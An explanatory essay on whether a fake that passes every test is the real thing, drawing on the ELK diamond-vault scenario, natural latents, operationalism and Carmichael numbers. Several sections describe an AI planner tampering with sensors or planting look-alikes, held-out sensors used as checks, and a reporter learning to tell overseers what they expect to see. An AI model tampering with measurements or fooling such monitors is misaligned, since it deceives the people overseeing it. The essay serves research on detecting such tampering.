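# Whether fooling every independent channel of evidence for a concept amounts to producing the real thing

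## What does it mean to fool every channel of evidence for a concept?

Many concepts can be recognised through several kinds of evidence. People can identify a diamond by its look, its hardness, its weight for its size, or how quickly it draws heat from a fingertip, and ordinarily these signs agree. Most counterfeits fail because they match only some of them. Glass, for example, sparkles but lacks a diamond's hardness. One line of argument holds that if a counterfeit passed every test, nobody could tell it from a real diamond. A bolder version holds that it would be a real diamond, because the word "diamond" refers only to whatever passes all the tests. Philosophers of language face this question when they ask what fixes the reference of a word like "gold", psychologists when they infer an unseen trait from a battery of scores, and AI researchers when they ask whether a system trained on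 sensor readings tracks the world or only the readings.

### A diamond in a vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond from theft. An AI system runs the machinery, searching for actions that it predicts will end with the owner's camera showing the diamond in place. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. When the owner sees a diamond on the screen at the end, the AI may have protected it, but it may also have swapped the stone for a fake or interfered with the camera.

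Suppose the vault has two cameras, a scale under the stone and a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat. Each of these is a channel, meaning one route by which someone can learn the state of a thing. Instruments are channels, and so are parts of the thing itself, such as a chip off the stone. If all the channels indicate a diamond, there are three ways it could have come about:

- Someone faked the readings. A screen showing a diamond hangs in front of each camera, and the scale and the probe put out whatever numbers the thief programmed into them. The pedestal may be empty.
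- Someone planted a fake object. The instruments work perfectly well, and they measure a look-alike stone that has the right appearance, weight and conductivity.
- A real diamond is on the pedestal, because it never left or because someone put one there.

Faking the readings and planting a fake object are both tampering, because they change what the channels report without making the reported state true. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, an essay responding to the vault report, describes tampering as any action that decouples the observations from the part of the world people care about. Only planting an object produces a counterfeit in the everyday sense, but the argument about fooling every channel covers both. "Counterfeit" here therefore means any thing or arrangement that produces the evidence for a concept but allegedly doesn't fall under it.

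A thief can combine a substitute object with tampered measurements. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a toy vault in computer code with three measurements: the maximum shine of the contents, their maximum hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one of their examples, the diamond is gone, a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check without tampering, and rewritten code supplies the expected shine and word. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a toy grid world that can be fooled in a similar way. Two cameras detect colour and a pressure plate detects weight, so a robot can push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and a different object, of diamond weight, onto the plate. No single object in that world then has all the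 properties of a diamond. Building one object that fools every channel is usually much harder than fooling each channel separately.

"A real diamond is on the pedestal" is also ambiguous. In the code vault of Roger and colleagues, the diamond counts as safe if any diamond object is in the vault at the end, even if it replaced the original. Someone who inherited the original from her grandmother would still consider it lost. Christiano and colleagues treat a quick swap for a fake as a central case of undetectable robbery, and the replacement of the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms over many years as a non-central one. Whether an exact replica is a counterfeit depends on whether the concept is "a diamond" or "the diamond that was here yesterday".

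### Latents, mediation and redundancy

The argument needs a more exact account of what it means for several channels to be evidence of one thing. We observe an image, a weight and a temperature curve, and explain all three by supposing that a diamond is present. In a model of these observations, the diamond's presence is a latent variable, which is an unobserved quantity used to explain what is observed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines two conditions that a latent variable L may meet with respect to channels X₁, …, Xₙ.

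Mediation is the condition that the channels are independent of one another once L is known. Their example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help to predict later rolls, but only because they carry information about the bias, and to somebody who already knew the bias they would be useless. In symbols:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ, L] = P[L] · P[X₁ | L] · … · P[Xₙ | L]

Redundancy is the condition that each channel alone is enough to fix L. For every channel i there is some function fᵢ such that

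L = fᵢ(Xᵢ)

Real channels are rarely that good, so an approximate version requires only that H(L | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i. Here ε is a small number, and H(L | Xᵢ) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains after observing channel i. If a diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, and a heat probe errs 1% of the time in either case, the probe reduces the uncertainty from one bit to about 0.08 bits.

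A latent that meets both conditions over a set of channels is a natural latent over those channels.

Either condition can hold without the other. The bias of a die mediates between single rolls, but a single roll gives a very poor estimate of it. Each of two batches of 500 rolls gives a reasonably good estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two batches. In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, and nearly all of that comes from coins that are close to fair. The majority result is therefore nearly redundant over the two batches.

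Their cleanest example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Take as channels the detailed states of several chunks of the gas, each large enough to contain a great many molecules and well separated from the others. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and it's the same temperature in all of them, which is redundancy. Molecular chaos wipes out everything else that one chunk could have revealed about another, so given the temperature the chunks are approximately independent, which is mediation. (The chunks are parts of the gas, whereas a camera image is an effect of the diamond, a difference that the definitions ignore.)

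In the vault example, mediation fails if L is "a diamond is present" and the stone could be any size. A larger diamond looks larger on camera and weighs more, so the image still helps predict the weight once we know a diamond is there. Adding the stone's size to L restores mediation but weakens redundancy, because a heat probe may give no information about size. The simplest solution is to specify the stone in advance, so that everybody knows its cut and weight and the only open question is whether it's there.

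Whether each condition holds also depends on the probability distribution, meaning which cases can occur and how often. Roger and colleagues divide their data into a trusted set, where no tampering succeeds, and an untrusted set, where it sometimes does. On the trusted set every measurement equals the truth, so "the diamond is in the vault" is trivially an exact natural latent over the three measurements. In the untrusted training data, 40 per cent of the examples are what they call real positives (all measurements positive, diamond present) and 10 per cent are fake positives (all measurements positive, diamond gone). Someone who sees three positive measurements there still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about the diamond. Tampering has reduced redundancy from perfect to poor, though the concept and the instruments are the same in both sets. A small ε measured in honest conditions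 therefore doesn't protect against a determined faker, because ε is an average and a rare fake barely changes it.

### Why anyone hoped for such concepts

Much of the interest in natural latents comes from the hope that different minds will settle on the same ones. Erik, Leon and Lawrence illustrate the idea in *Natural Abstractions*, an outside summary and critique of Wentworth's research programme, with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can't predict what difference the movement of each hair on the cat makes, but the cat's position and heading matter a lot, and would matter to almost any creature in the mouse's place. Wentworth and Lorell add two reasons that are more mathematical. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the correlations between the channels, which suits a mind with limited memory. It is also the largest body of information that every channel carries,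 which suits a mind that needs to avoid depending on any one input. Both reasons rest on a theorem that a latent which mediates between the channels determines any latent which is redundant over them.

If AI systems form the same concepts as people, engineers might be able to set a system's goal by finding the right concept inside it and pointing to that concept. In the luckiest case Erik and colleagues describe, human values would be among the shared concepts. That hope would be in some trouble if the system's concept of a diamond fit both a real diamond and an arrangement that looked like one on every sensor. The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the hope, because it applies only to two agents who already make the same predictions about a given set of observables, and whose latents each explain all the dependence between those observables.

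Not every concept is redundant at every scale. Any small patch of a turning gear gives the speed of rotation, as Erik and colleagues note, but the velocity of one atom in the gear can't be recovered from a patch on the far side. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom in the same state could be in a cat or an elephant, but a strand of DNA or a clear view of the face would be enough. Similarly, a lone carbon atom could come from diamond or graphite, so identifying diamond takes a piece large enough to show how the atoms are arranged. "Every channel" therefore has to include only the pieces and effects big enough to carry the evidence.

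### How many channels is "every" channel?

The phrase has at least three readings, and the argument changes a good deal from one to the next.

On the narrowest reading, "every channel" means every channel now in use, which in the vault is two cameras, a scale and a probe. A thief has to fool only these four. Adding a sensor gives the thief one more to fool, and a sensor the thief doesn't know about may catch a fake that passes all the others. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* builds on this by proposing that the system that plans the vault's actions choose them by their predicted effect on some of the sensors, while its overseers hold back others for cross-checking. The planner then has no incentive to fool the held-back sensors, though it may fool them by accident.

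A broader reading includes every channel anyone could feasibly use, given the instruments, money and time available. Christiano and colleagues regard a person sent to look as one more sensor, and their worst case is a vault system that incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. Feasible channels also include things that don't look like sensors, such as old records and the plan itself. Earlier photographs may show a tiny flaw in the stone that today's image will lack if the thief doesn't know about it. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* considers a thief who has the real diamond to copy from and can make the predicted readings exactly the same whether or not the theft succeeds. It points out that the sequence of actions still carries information about whether a theft took place, so the evidence can differ even when every instrument gives the same reading.

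The widest reading counts every physical effect the thing has, measured or not, including the light that falls on a bare wall and the faint warmth that the diamond passes to the pedestal. Very little tampering can fool every channel in this sense. A screen in front of a camera, for example, has a back, draws current and casts a shadow. If the concept is "the owner's diamond is on the pedestal", even the contents of the thief's bag are evidence. The Alignment Research Center considers a robber who leaves a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. The replica then affects its surroundings just as the original would have, but the swap itself was a huge disturbance with its own effects.

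### Two conclusions that are easy to run together

If a counterfeit fools every channel, on some fixed reading of "every", we might conclude that nobody could tell it from the real thing (the indistinguishability claim) or, more strongly, that it is the real thing (the identity claim).

The thief with perfect knowledge of the diamond shows the difference between indistinguishability and identity. By stipulation, the instruments give the same readings in both cases, though the diamond is missing in one. Anybody who finds this coherent has accepted that the cases are indistinguishable, at least by instruments, and rejected the claim that they are identical. Alignment Research Center comes close to the identity claim when they say it is plausible to define a robber's action as not stealing the diamond if the diamond goes on appearing on camera "for the normal reason". But this condition requires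 more than a matching appearance. The normal reason is that light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, and they hold that even an atom-perfect replica fails that test.

How defensible each claim is depends on what "every channel" covers. If it covers only the channels now in use, a fake that fools them all is indistinguishable from the real thing only until someone adds another instrument, and the claim that it is the real thing is absurd. If being a diamond meant only passing the installed tests, then in a vault with one camera, a good enough photograph would be a diamond, and it would stop being one when someone installed a scale, even though the photograph itself hadn't changed.

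If an object passes as a diamond on every feasible channel of evidence, it is almost by definition indistinguishable from one. To conclude that it is a diamond, we must also assume that the best available tests could not miss any fact about being a diamond. Someone living before X-ray crystallography would have been wrong to assume this.

The claim that fooling every channel amounts to producing the real thing is most attractive when the channels cover every physical effect, but then it is also hard to find anything the claim applies to. An object with all the effects of a diamond scatters X-rays as a carbon lattice does and burns to carbon dioxide. Someone who still called it a counterfeit would have to point to a hidden nature that makes no difference to anything, or to where the object came from.

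## Why might something that passes every independent test be the real thing?

The idea that a good enough fake stops being a fake sounds like wordplay, but the reasoning behind it is short, and most of its steps have serious defenders. Nobody seems to have published the whole of it as one argument, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. People can learn whether a thing is a diamond only through channels of evidence.
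2. On every channel, the counterfeit gives a reading that a real diamond would give.
3. So nobody could tell the counterfeit from a real diamond.
4. The concept "diamond" picks out something that all the channels share, and each channel alone is enough to settle whether it applies.
5. There is nothing more to being a diamond than what the channels share.
6. So the counterfeit is a diamond.

Line 3, the indistinguishability claim, follows from lines 1 and 2 alone. It is about what people can find out, while line 6, the identity claim, is about the stone. The step from line 3 to line 6 depends almost entirely on line 5.

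Line 1 is close to the starting point of Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who thought that we don't know what a concept means until we have a way of measuring it. Line 2 is a stipulation about the counterfeit. Line 4 is redundancy as Wentworth and Lorell define it. Erik and colleagues, summarizing Wentworth's programme, call the general proposal the Redundant Information Hypothesis and distinguish it from the claim that many minds learn similar concepts. Line 5 is Bridgman's early view, a strong one that Wentworth and Lorell don't assert. People who dislike Bridgman's reason for line 5 might try to reach the conclusion from either of two other principles. The first is that whatever many independent methods detect is real. The second is that things alike in every property are one thing, or at least one kind of thing.

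### When the concept is a function of the readings

The mathematical version of the argument looks almost too easy. Suppose we define the latent variable "diamond or not" by the redundancy condition, L = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every channel i. The counterfeit gives diamond readings on every channel, so every fᵢ returns "diamond" and L is "diamond". No other fact about the pedestal could change the answer, because L has no other inputs.

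This argument is valid, but it proves too much. If L is a function of each channel separately, then one channel is enough to determine L, and a good photograph counts as a diamond even in a vault with a scale. Exact redundancy also rules out disagreement between channels. Wentworth and Lorell point out that with two channels it requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. A piece of glass that looks right but has the wrong weight violates this equation, so exact redundancy gives it probability zero. There are plenty of glass diamonds, so the redundancy of "diamond" can't be exact.

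The obvious fix is to define a diamond as whatever gets a "yes" from all the channels together, which correctly excludes glass. But this new variable isn't redundant, because the camera image alone doesn't determine what the scale will read. So in a world with partial fakes, line 4 of the argument is only approximately true, and the sensible way to fill in line 5 uses a different variable from the one line 4 describes.

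It also matters whether the variable describes the evidence or the thing the evidence is about. To illustrate redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell use a picture of a bike in which any small patch is enough to tell the bike's colour. If somebody recolours the whole picture from blue to red, every patch becomes red, and the quantity computed from the patches is red by definition. Most people would say that the bike in the picture is now red but the actual bike is still blue. Someone can consistently use "the colour of the bike" to mean the quantity computed from the patches, but they are then talking about the picture rather than the bike.

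### What the theorem about mediators adds

The main theorem about natural latents seems like it might supply the missing support. Wentworth and Lorell designed it for a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two people can make exactly the same predictions using models with completely different internal structures, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when one person's latent variables must still be translatable into the other's.

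Let M be any latent that mediates between the channels, and R any latent that is redundant over them. By the theorem, R is a function of M, so anyone who knows M can work out R.

Suppose there are two channels, a camera image and a weight. Mediation means that the image carries no information about the weight once we know M. The image alone determines R, and so does the weight alone. If R could still take two values once we knew M, we could learn which from the image. We would then also learn something about the weight, because the weight has to yield the same R. That contradicts mediation, so M must already determine R.

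An approximate version holds too. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and each channel leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If two heat probes err independently 1% of the time, ε_red is 0.08 bits, as calculated earlier. Any latent that fully explains the correlation between their readings therefore leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the diamond.

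If two latents are natural over the same channels, the theorem applies in both directions and each determines the other. This helps the argument by answering a critic who claims to have a different concept of diamond, one that explains all the readings equally well and is just as easy to read off any instrument, but excludes the fake. If both concepts meet the conditions exactly, they are relabellings of each other, so one can't exclude a fake that the other includes in any case to which the model gives positive probability.

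Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. Suppose Alice wants her concept to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses to explain the readings. Bob could use the raw camera image as his latent, because the image and the weight are trivially independent once the image is known. Alice's concept must then be a function of the image. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of the weight. Translation is therefore guaranteed only if each reading alone determines her concept.

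We can lose the guarantee without losing the concept, and the theorem holds in only one direction. A vault, for example, might hold a diamond, a perfect fake or nothing. Every instrument reads "yes" for the diamond and for the fake, and "no" when the vault is empty. The full state of the vault is a mediator, since someone who knows it learns nothing about one instrument from another. That state determines whether the instruments read "yes", as the theorem requires, but a "yes" doesn't determine whether the vault holds the diamond or the fake. There can still be a fact that separates the two, and the theorem implies only that this fact isn't something the instruments share.

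Suppose the vault holds the real diamond with probability 49.9%, the perfect fake with probability 0.1%, and an empty pedestal with probability 50%. The latent "the instruments read yes" is exactly natural. The latent "a real diamond is present" is approximately natural. Each instrument leaves about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about it, and it falls short of perfect mediation between any two instruments by about 0.01 bits. The two latents nearly determine each other, as the approximate theorem implies. They differ only in the disputed case, when the vault contains the perfect fake.

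So the theorem gives good reason to think that two observers with the same evidence will share a concept in ordinary cases. But it doesn't support the claim that this concept is "reads as a diamond" rather than "is a diamond", because its premises are only about people's models and their predictions about the readings, not about what is on the pedestal.

### Bridgman and the meaning of measurement

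Bridgman would have supplied the missing premise with a theory of meaning. He won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on the physics of high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known pressure gauge broke down. He could hardly say what pressure he had reached until he invented a new way to measure it.

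Bridgman took a similar lesson from Einstein. To judge whether two events in the same place happen at the same time, we can watch them. For events that are far apart we need another procedure. Einstein's was to have light travel from each event to the midpoint between them and check whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought "at the same time" had no definite meaning for distant events until somebody chose a procedure. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he generalised this to the claim that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a doctrine that became known as operationalism.

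If that's right, line 5 of the argument needs no further defence. To call something a diamond is to say that it gives certain results under certain operations. The counterfeit gives those results, so it would be a diamond by definition, just as a man who has never married is a bachelor by definition.

The classic objection is that operationalism yields far too many concepts. Bridgman's favourite example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light there and back. He concluded that these different operations strictly define different concepts, which ought to have different names. By the same reasoning, the vault with two cameras, a scale and a heat probe involves a camera-diamond, a scale-diamond and a probe-diamond. The counterfeit satisfies all three concepts, but there is no longer a single concept of diamond for it to satisfy.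 Operationalism therefore supports line 5 of the argument but requires giving up line 4, the claim that several channels are evidence of one thing.

Bridgman replied that we may keep one name where the operations overlap and give the same numbers. He regarded this as a practical convenience and was wary of inferring that the operations measured one thing, which he thought somebody had to demonstrate. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, answered that this would leave science with endlessly many concepts of length and temperature and no simple account connecting them. That is a fair objection to operationalism in general.

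A different objection matters more for the counterfeit.

The philosopher Donald Gillies argued that, on the extreme version of operationalism, any method of measurement that defines a concept is automatically valid by convention, so nobody can ask whether it is a good one. Yet people who build instruments constantly ask whether their instruments are any good. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the example of the galvanometer, which shows electric current by the movement of a needle. Its makers keep the needle light to reduce inertia, mount it on jewelled bearings to reduce friction, and shield it from stray influences. These steps would make no sense if "current" just meant whatever the needle shows.

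Later operationists had a better answer. In the 1950s psychologists began to use several operations for one concept and to treat each as a provisional indicator of it. Edward Tolman had already measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, because he needed something he could control in an experiment, but he didn't deny that hunger was a feeling. This approach gets rid of the surplus concepts, but only by giving up line 5, since an indicator can be inaccurate. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

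### Wimsatt and agreement between methods

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, starts from agreement between methods, which Bridgman distrusted. In a 1981 paper that Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, he calls a thing robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. He treats robustness as a criterion of reality. We take a table to be real because we see its edges roughly where we feel them, and an illusion that fooled all the senses so consistently would be very rare.

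Wimsatt finds the same idea behind an old distinction in philosophy. Galileo, Descartes and Locke thought that shape and size belonged to objects themselves, whereas colour and taste arose in the perceiver. People can detect shape and size with more than one sense, but colour and taste with only one.

If each of m methods has probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that they are all wrong is pᵐ. For example, a fake diamond with a 10% chance of passing each of four such tests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all four. A stone that passes all four is therefore much more likely to be a diamond than a stone that has passed a single test.

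But the multiplication works only if the errors are independent. Suppose that one time in a hundred a thief takes control of the whole instrument panel and makes every instrument read "diamond". This is a shared override, a single cause other than the thing itself that sets many channels at once. The chance that all four tests are wrong is now slightly over 1 in 100, about a hundred times what the multiplication suggested. Adding four hundred more instruments to the same panel would still leave it at 1 in 100. Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness. He cites a criticism of IQ scales along these lines and warns that even the best investigators can miss such failures for a long time.

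Tests can be independent in the required sense even when their results are statistically correlated. A mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer give strongly correlated readings because they measure the same temperature. Eronen, in *Robustness and Reality*, suggests that the methods should rest at least partly on different theoretical assumptions, physical processes or experimental set-ups, and that they shouldn't share any doubtful assumption. He admits that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of this independence. Mediation captures part of it. Once we know whether a diamond is there, an error in one instrument shouldn't make an error in another more or less likely. A shared override violates this condition, because when the pedestal is empty, a false "yes" from the camera makes a false "yes" from the scale much more likely.

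Number theory has an example of tests whose errors look independent but aren't. If n is prime, then n divides aⁿ − a for every whole number a. The Fermat test checks this for a chosen a, and if n doesn't divide aⁿ − a, then n isn't prime. Each a gives a new test. For most composite numbers, at least half of the choices of a that share no factor with n show that n is composite, so the probability that ten random choices from among them all fail to show this is at most 1 in 1,024. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. It is the smallest Carmichael number, and one fact about its factors makes all of the infinitely many tests fail to detect that it is composite.

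The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares tampered sensors that show smiling faces to Carmichael numbers, which pass the Fermat test without being prime. We introduce "n is prime" to explain why numbers pass the test, much as we might introduce "there is a happy human" to explain why sensors show smiling faces. The analogy also works against the identity claim. If the Fermat test were the only practical test, people might be unable to tell 561 from a prime, but it would still be divisible by 3. A defender of line 5 can reply that "prime" has a definition apart from the test, and that "diamond" may not. The defender would need an argument about diamonds to support that reply, and agreement between the tests doesn't supply one.

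Even genuine independence supports a weaker conclusion than line 6. Eronen argues that robustness justifies us in believing that something is real but is not what makes it real. One reason is that robustness comes in degrees and changes over time, while most philosophers would deny that reality does. In the late 1960s, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of cells in cats' retinas and found three whose firing rose steadily with the brightness of the light. No other experiment had found such cells and no theory predicted them, and Barlow and Levick thought it risky to treat them as a distinct type. Decades later, researchers studying a light-sensitive pigment called melanopsin identified a rare type of retinal cell that behaved in much the same way, and could detect it by staining, electrical recording and genetic experiments. These were very probably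 the same type of cell, and cats had it before the evidence for it became robust.

Real things can also fail to be robust. When scientists combined many satellite pictures of Mars to remove random noise, the processing removed the moon Deimos as well, because it was never in the same place twice. They knew it was there, so they could adjust the program to bring it back.

If the thief has faked the readings, the agreement between instruments is not evidence of a stone, and there may not be one. If the thief has planted a look-alike, the readings are accurate, and robust detection is good evidence of a real object with a certain hardness, weight and conductivity. Whether an object with those properties must be a diamond is still open.

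### Likeness in every property

Leibniz held a principle that might close the remaining gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* reports, he wrote in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* that no two distinct substances exactly resemble each other. In modern notation, where F ranges over properties:

If F(x) ↔ F(y) for every F, then x = y

The converse, that a thing can't differ from itself, is much less controversial. It lets us show that two things are distinct by finding a difference between them, but it doesn't let us infer that they are the same because we failed to find one.

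Leibniz's principle is about when things are the same object, but the counterfeit argument usually needs a principle about when they are the same kind of thing. The stone on the pedestal and the stone in the thief's bag are two separate stones, and the argument claims that if they're alike in every property, then either both are diamonds or neither is.

The difference matters because the best-known objection to Leibniz leaves the claim about kinds untouched. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952), a dialogue between a defender and a critic of Leibniz's principle, describes a universe containing only two iron spheres of the same diameter, some distance apart. Any general description of one sphere, including its distance from another iron sphere, is equally true of the other, yet there are two of them. A defender of Leibniz can answer that each sphere has the property of being *that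 very sphere*, which the other lacks, but this makes the principle trivial. If Black is right, likeness in every general respect doesn't make the replica the diamond that was on the pedestal yesterday. It could still make the replica a diamond, just as both of Black's spheres are iron.

The principle that things alike in every property belong to the same kind is hard to deny, but it is also hard to use. If "every property" includes being a diamond, we would have to know already that the counterfeit was a diamond before we could say that it was alike in every property. If "every property" means every property that the tests detect, the counterfeit matches a diamond by stipulation, but the principle then implies that no two kinds of thing ever agree on all the tests. A counterexample is 561, which is composite but agrees with a prime number on every Fermat test. Two things can match in every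 tested property and still differ, either in a property that an unrun test would detect or in one that no test would reveal.

A defender can take a middle position by listing the properties that make something a diamond. A chemist might say that a diamond is carbon with its atoms arranged in a certain lattice. If the tests establish both the element and the arrangement, then anything that passes them is a diamond, not a counterfeit. This is a good argument for diamonds, but it relies on a claim about what diamonds are, which chemists had to discover. The tests matter only because they detect the element and the lattice. A similar argument about an original painting would need a different list of properties, including the painter's identity.

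## Does "every test" include the ones nobody is running?

The second line of the argument is a stipulation that the counterfeit gives the right result on every channel. How much a counterfeiter must do to satisfy it depends on which of the three interpretations of "every channel" we adopt.

If "every test" means only the channels in use, fooling them all is a modest requirement, and the owner can try to catch the fake by holding some sensors back for cross-checking. John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the paper on natural latents, worked out this idea for the diamond vault.

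### Sensors the planner has no reason to fool

In Wentworth's version of the vault, a predictor forecasts what the sensors will show under any given plan, and a planner searches for the plan with the best forecast. The owner divides the sensors into a watched set, Obs, and a held-out set, Hold. The predictor forecasts both, so it encodes the distribution

P[Obs, Hold | do(A)]

where A is the plan. The "do" marks an intervention: somebody sets A from outside, which changes A's effects but not its causes. If the plan starts after time n, it can't alter any reading taken up to n. The planner chooses

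A* = argmax over A of E[u(Obs after n) | do(A), Obs up to n]

In words, it takes the watched readings so far and picks the plan that gives the later watched readings the highest expected score, u.

The planner's score doesn't depend on the held-out sensors. Suppose one plan fakes a diamond on only the watched sensors and another fakes it on all of them. If both plans produce the same watched readings, they get the same score, and the planner has no reason to choose one over the other. If fooling the held-out sensors would lower the score at all, the planner chooses the plan that leaves them alone. For example, a spare screen might raise the chance of a perfect picture on the watched cameras from 98% to 99%, so the planner would use it there instead of in front of a held-out camera.

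The owner then compares the two forecasts. If the watched cameras would show a diamond and the held-out ones an empty pedestal, the mismatch indicates tampering, and the owner can reject the plan before it is carried out. Wentworth thinks this is probably enough to detect tampering by the planner itself. It isn't enough to detect tampering by an outside thief, who may want to fool the owner and so has a reason to cover every sensor.

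Even without a thief, the planner can fool the held-out sensors by accident. If two identical cameras sit side by side on the ceiling, one watched and one held out, their images should agree apart from a shift of a pixel or so. A small screen right in front of the watched camera would make the images differ, but a large screen further away would block both views and keep them in agreement. A look-alike stone on the pedestal would keep any number of cameras in agreement.

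Adding cameras can make this worse. If there is one watched camera, the easiest fake is probably to cover its lens. If there are a hundred cameras and the owner holds out five, the planner has to cover ninety-five lenses or make one good look-alike. The look-alike may well be easier, and it would also fool the five held-out cameras. The owner does better to hold out a whole kind of measurement, chosen so that faking the watched kinds doesn't make it easier to fake. For instance, a held-out heat probe will detect a glass stone that looks perfect on every camera.

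The check also loses value each time a design fails it and the engineers try again. A design can fake only the watched sensors and fail, fake both sets and pass, or be honest and pass. Each failure is evidence that tampering is easy for systems of this type, which makes the next pass more suspicious. As an invented example, suppose the engineers start out thinking that tampering is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, 10% of designs fail the check, 1% fake both sets and 89% are honest. If it's easy, the figures are 80%, 15% and 5%. If the first design passes, the chance that it is faking both sets is about 15%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 48%, and after two failures it is 70%.

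That calculation treats each new design as independent of the last. But engineers who study why a design failed and adjust it until the mismatch goes away are optimising against the check, and may end up with a design that fools both sets of sensors. One critic concluded that the proposal was mainly a way to find out, once, that the vault's design had failed. Another thought the evidence would weaken more gradually, particularly if the owner kept several layers of held-out sensors and consulted each layer only after the previous one had given a clean result.

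Despite these weaknesses, a held-out probe can show that a stone is glass while the watched cameras still show a diamond, so fooling the watched sensors is not enough to produce a real diamond.

### Infinitely many tests of the same kind

Adding more tests may not solve the problem. The composite number 561, for example, passes the Fermat test for every base.

By Fermat's theorem, if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then dividing aᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, 11 or 17, whenever that prime doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. (If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0.) Each of the three primes therefore divides a⁵⁶¹ − a for every a, and so does their product, 561. The Fermat test checks only whether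 n divides aⁿ − a, so 561 passes it for every a.

The Alignment Research Center describes Carmichael numbers as passing the test because of favourable coincidences, in which the traces of their factors happen to cancel. A prime number passes for a much simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is itself.

A different kind of test exposes 561 at once. Its digits add up to 12, so it is divisible by 3. Trial division is far too slow for numbers with hundreds of digits, but the Rabin–Miller test is fast and doesn't have the Fermat test's weakness. It relies on the fact that, in arithmetic with remainders modulo an odd prime, the number 1 has only two square roots, 1 and −1. With base 2 and modulo 561:

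2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1

2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67

Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67 must be a square root of 1 modulo 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, so 561 is composite. We can also find its factors from 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, because 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68. The Fermat test with base 2 involves much the same multiplications but doesn't detect that 561 is composite, because it uses only the final result.

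A single run of the better test, Rabin–Miller, can also go wrong. The number 2,047, which is 23 × 89, passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. However, no composite number passes for every base, and any odd composite number fails for at least three-quarters of them.

Whether passing every test makes a number prime depends little on how many tests there are. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so for a number the size of 561 we need only try the nine primes up to 23. If none of them divides it, the number is prime by definition. Passing infinitely many Fermat tests would not establish that. The identity claim is therefore true of trial division and false of Fermat tests, and we have to know what a prime number is to tell which is which.

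In many real cases, nobody knows whether a fake could pass every test. To check whether a number is prime, number theorists often combine a Rabin–Miller test using base 2 with a Lucas test, which works on different principles. Some composite numbers pass the first test and some pass the second, but nobody has found one that passes both or proved that none exists.

Carmichael numbers are rare, so someone testing numbers picked at random could ignore them. The Alignment Research Center worries about what happens when we search for numbers that pass the test. Suppose we want a large prime with some further property that is rare among primes but common among composites. If we use the Fermat test as our definition of a prime and search until something passes, we may well end up with a Carmichael number. A test that works very well on random cases can therefore work poorly on cases found by searching.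 Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years but didn't find a fast test without this weakness until the 1970s.

### Sensors and experiments nobody has tried

The broader reading of "every channel" includes every test that anyone could feasibly run. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several ways to use those tests (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). Paul Christiano wrote it for ARC, the research centre behind the original vault report, which he co-wrote. He claims only that each approach could fail, and doesn't estimate how likely failure is.

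The simplest is another version of held-out sensors. Here the owner trains a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" During training, people look at extra sensors that the predictor never had to forecast, and correct the reporter's answers. They hope that the reporter will learn to say what is actually in the vault. Christiano's worry is that it will learn to work out what the people are going to see on all the sensors, and then give the answer they would give. This needn't take much more computation than doing the same for the original sensors. The system might spot the extra sensors, or infer them from what the owner has done before, and where it isn't sure it can guess. (Wentworth's scheme avoids this problem by having no reporter. It only compares forecasts.)

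A more ambitious proposal has the owner install sensors at random and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask for the readings of thousands of sensors that nobody has built. If this worked, it would come close to giving them every feasible channel at once.

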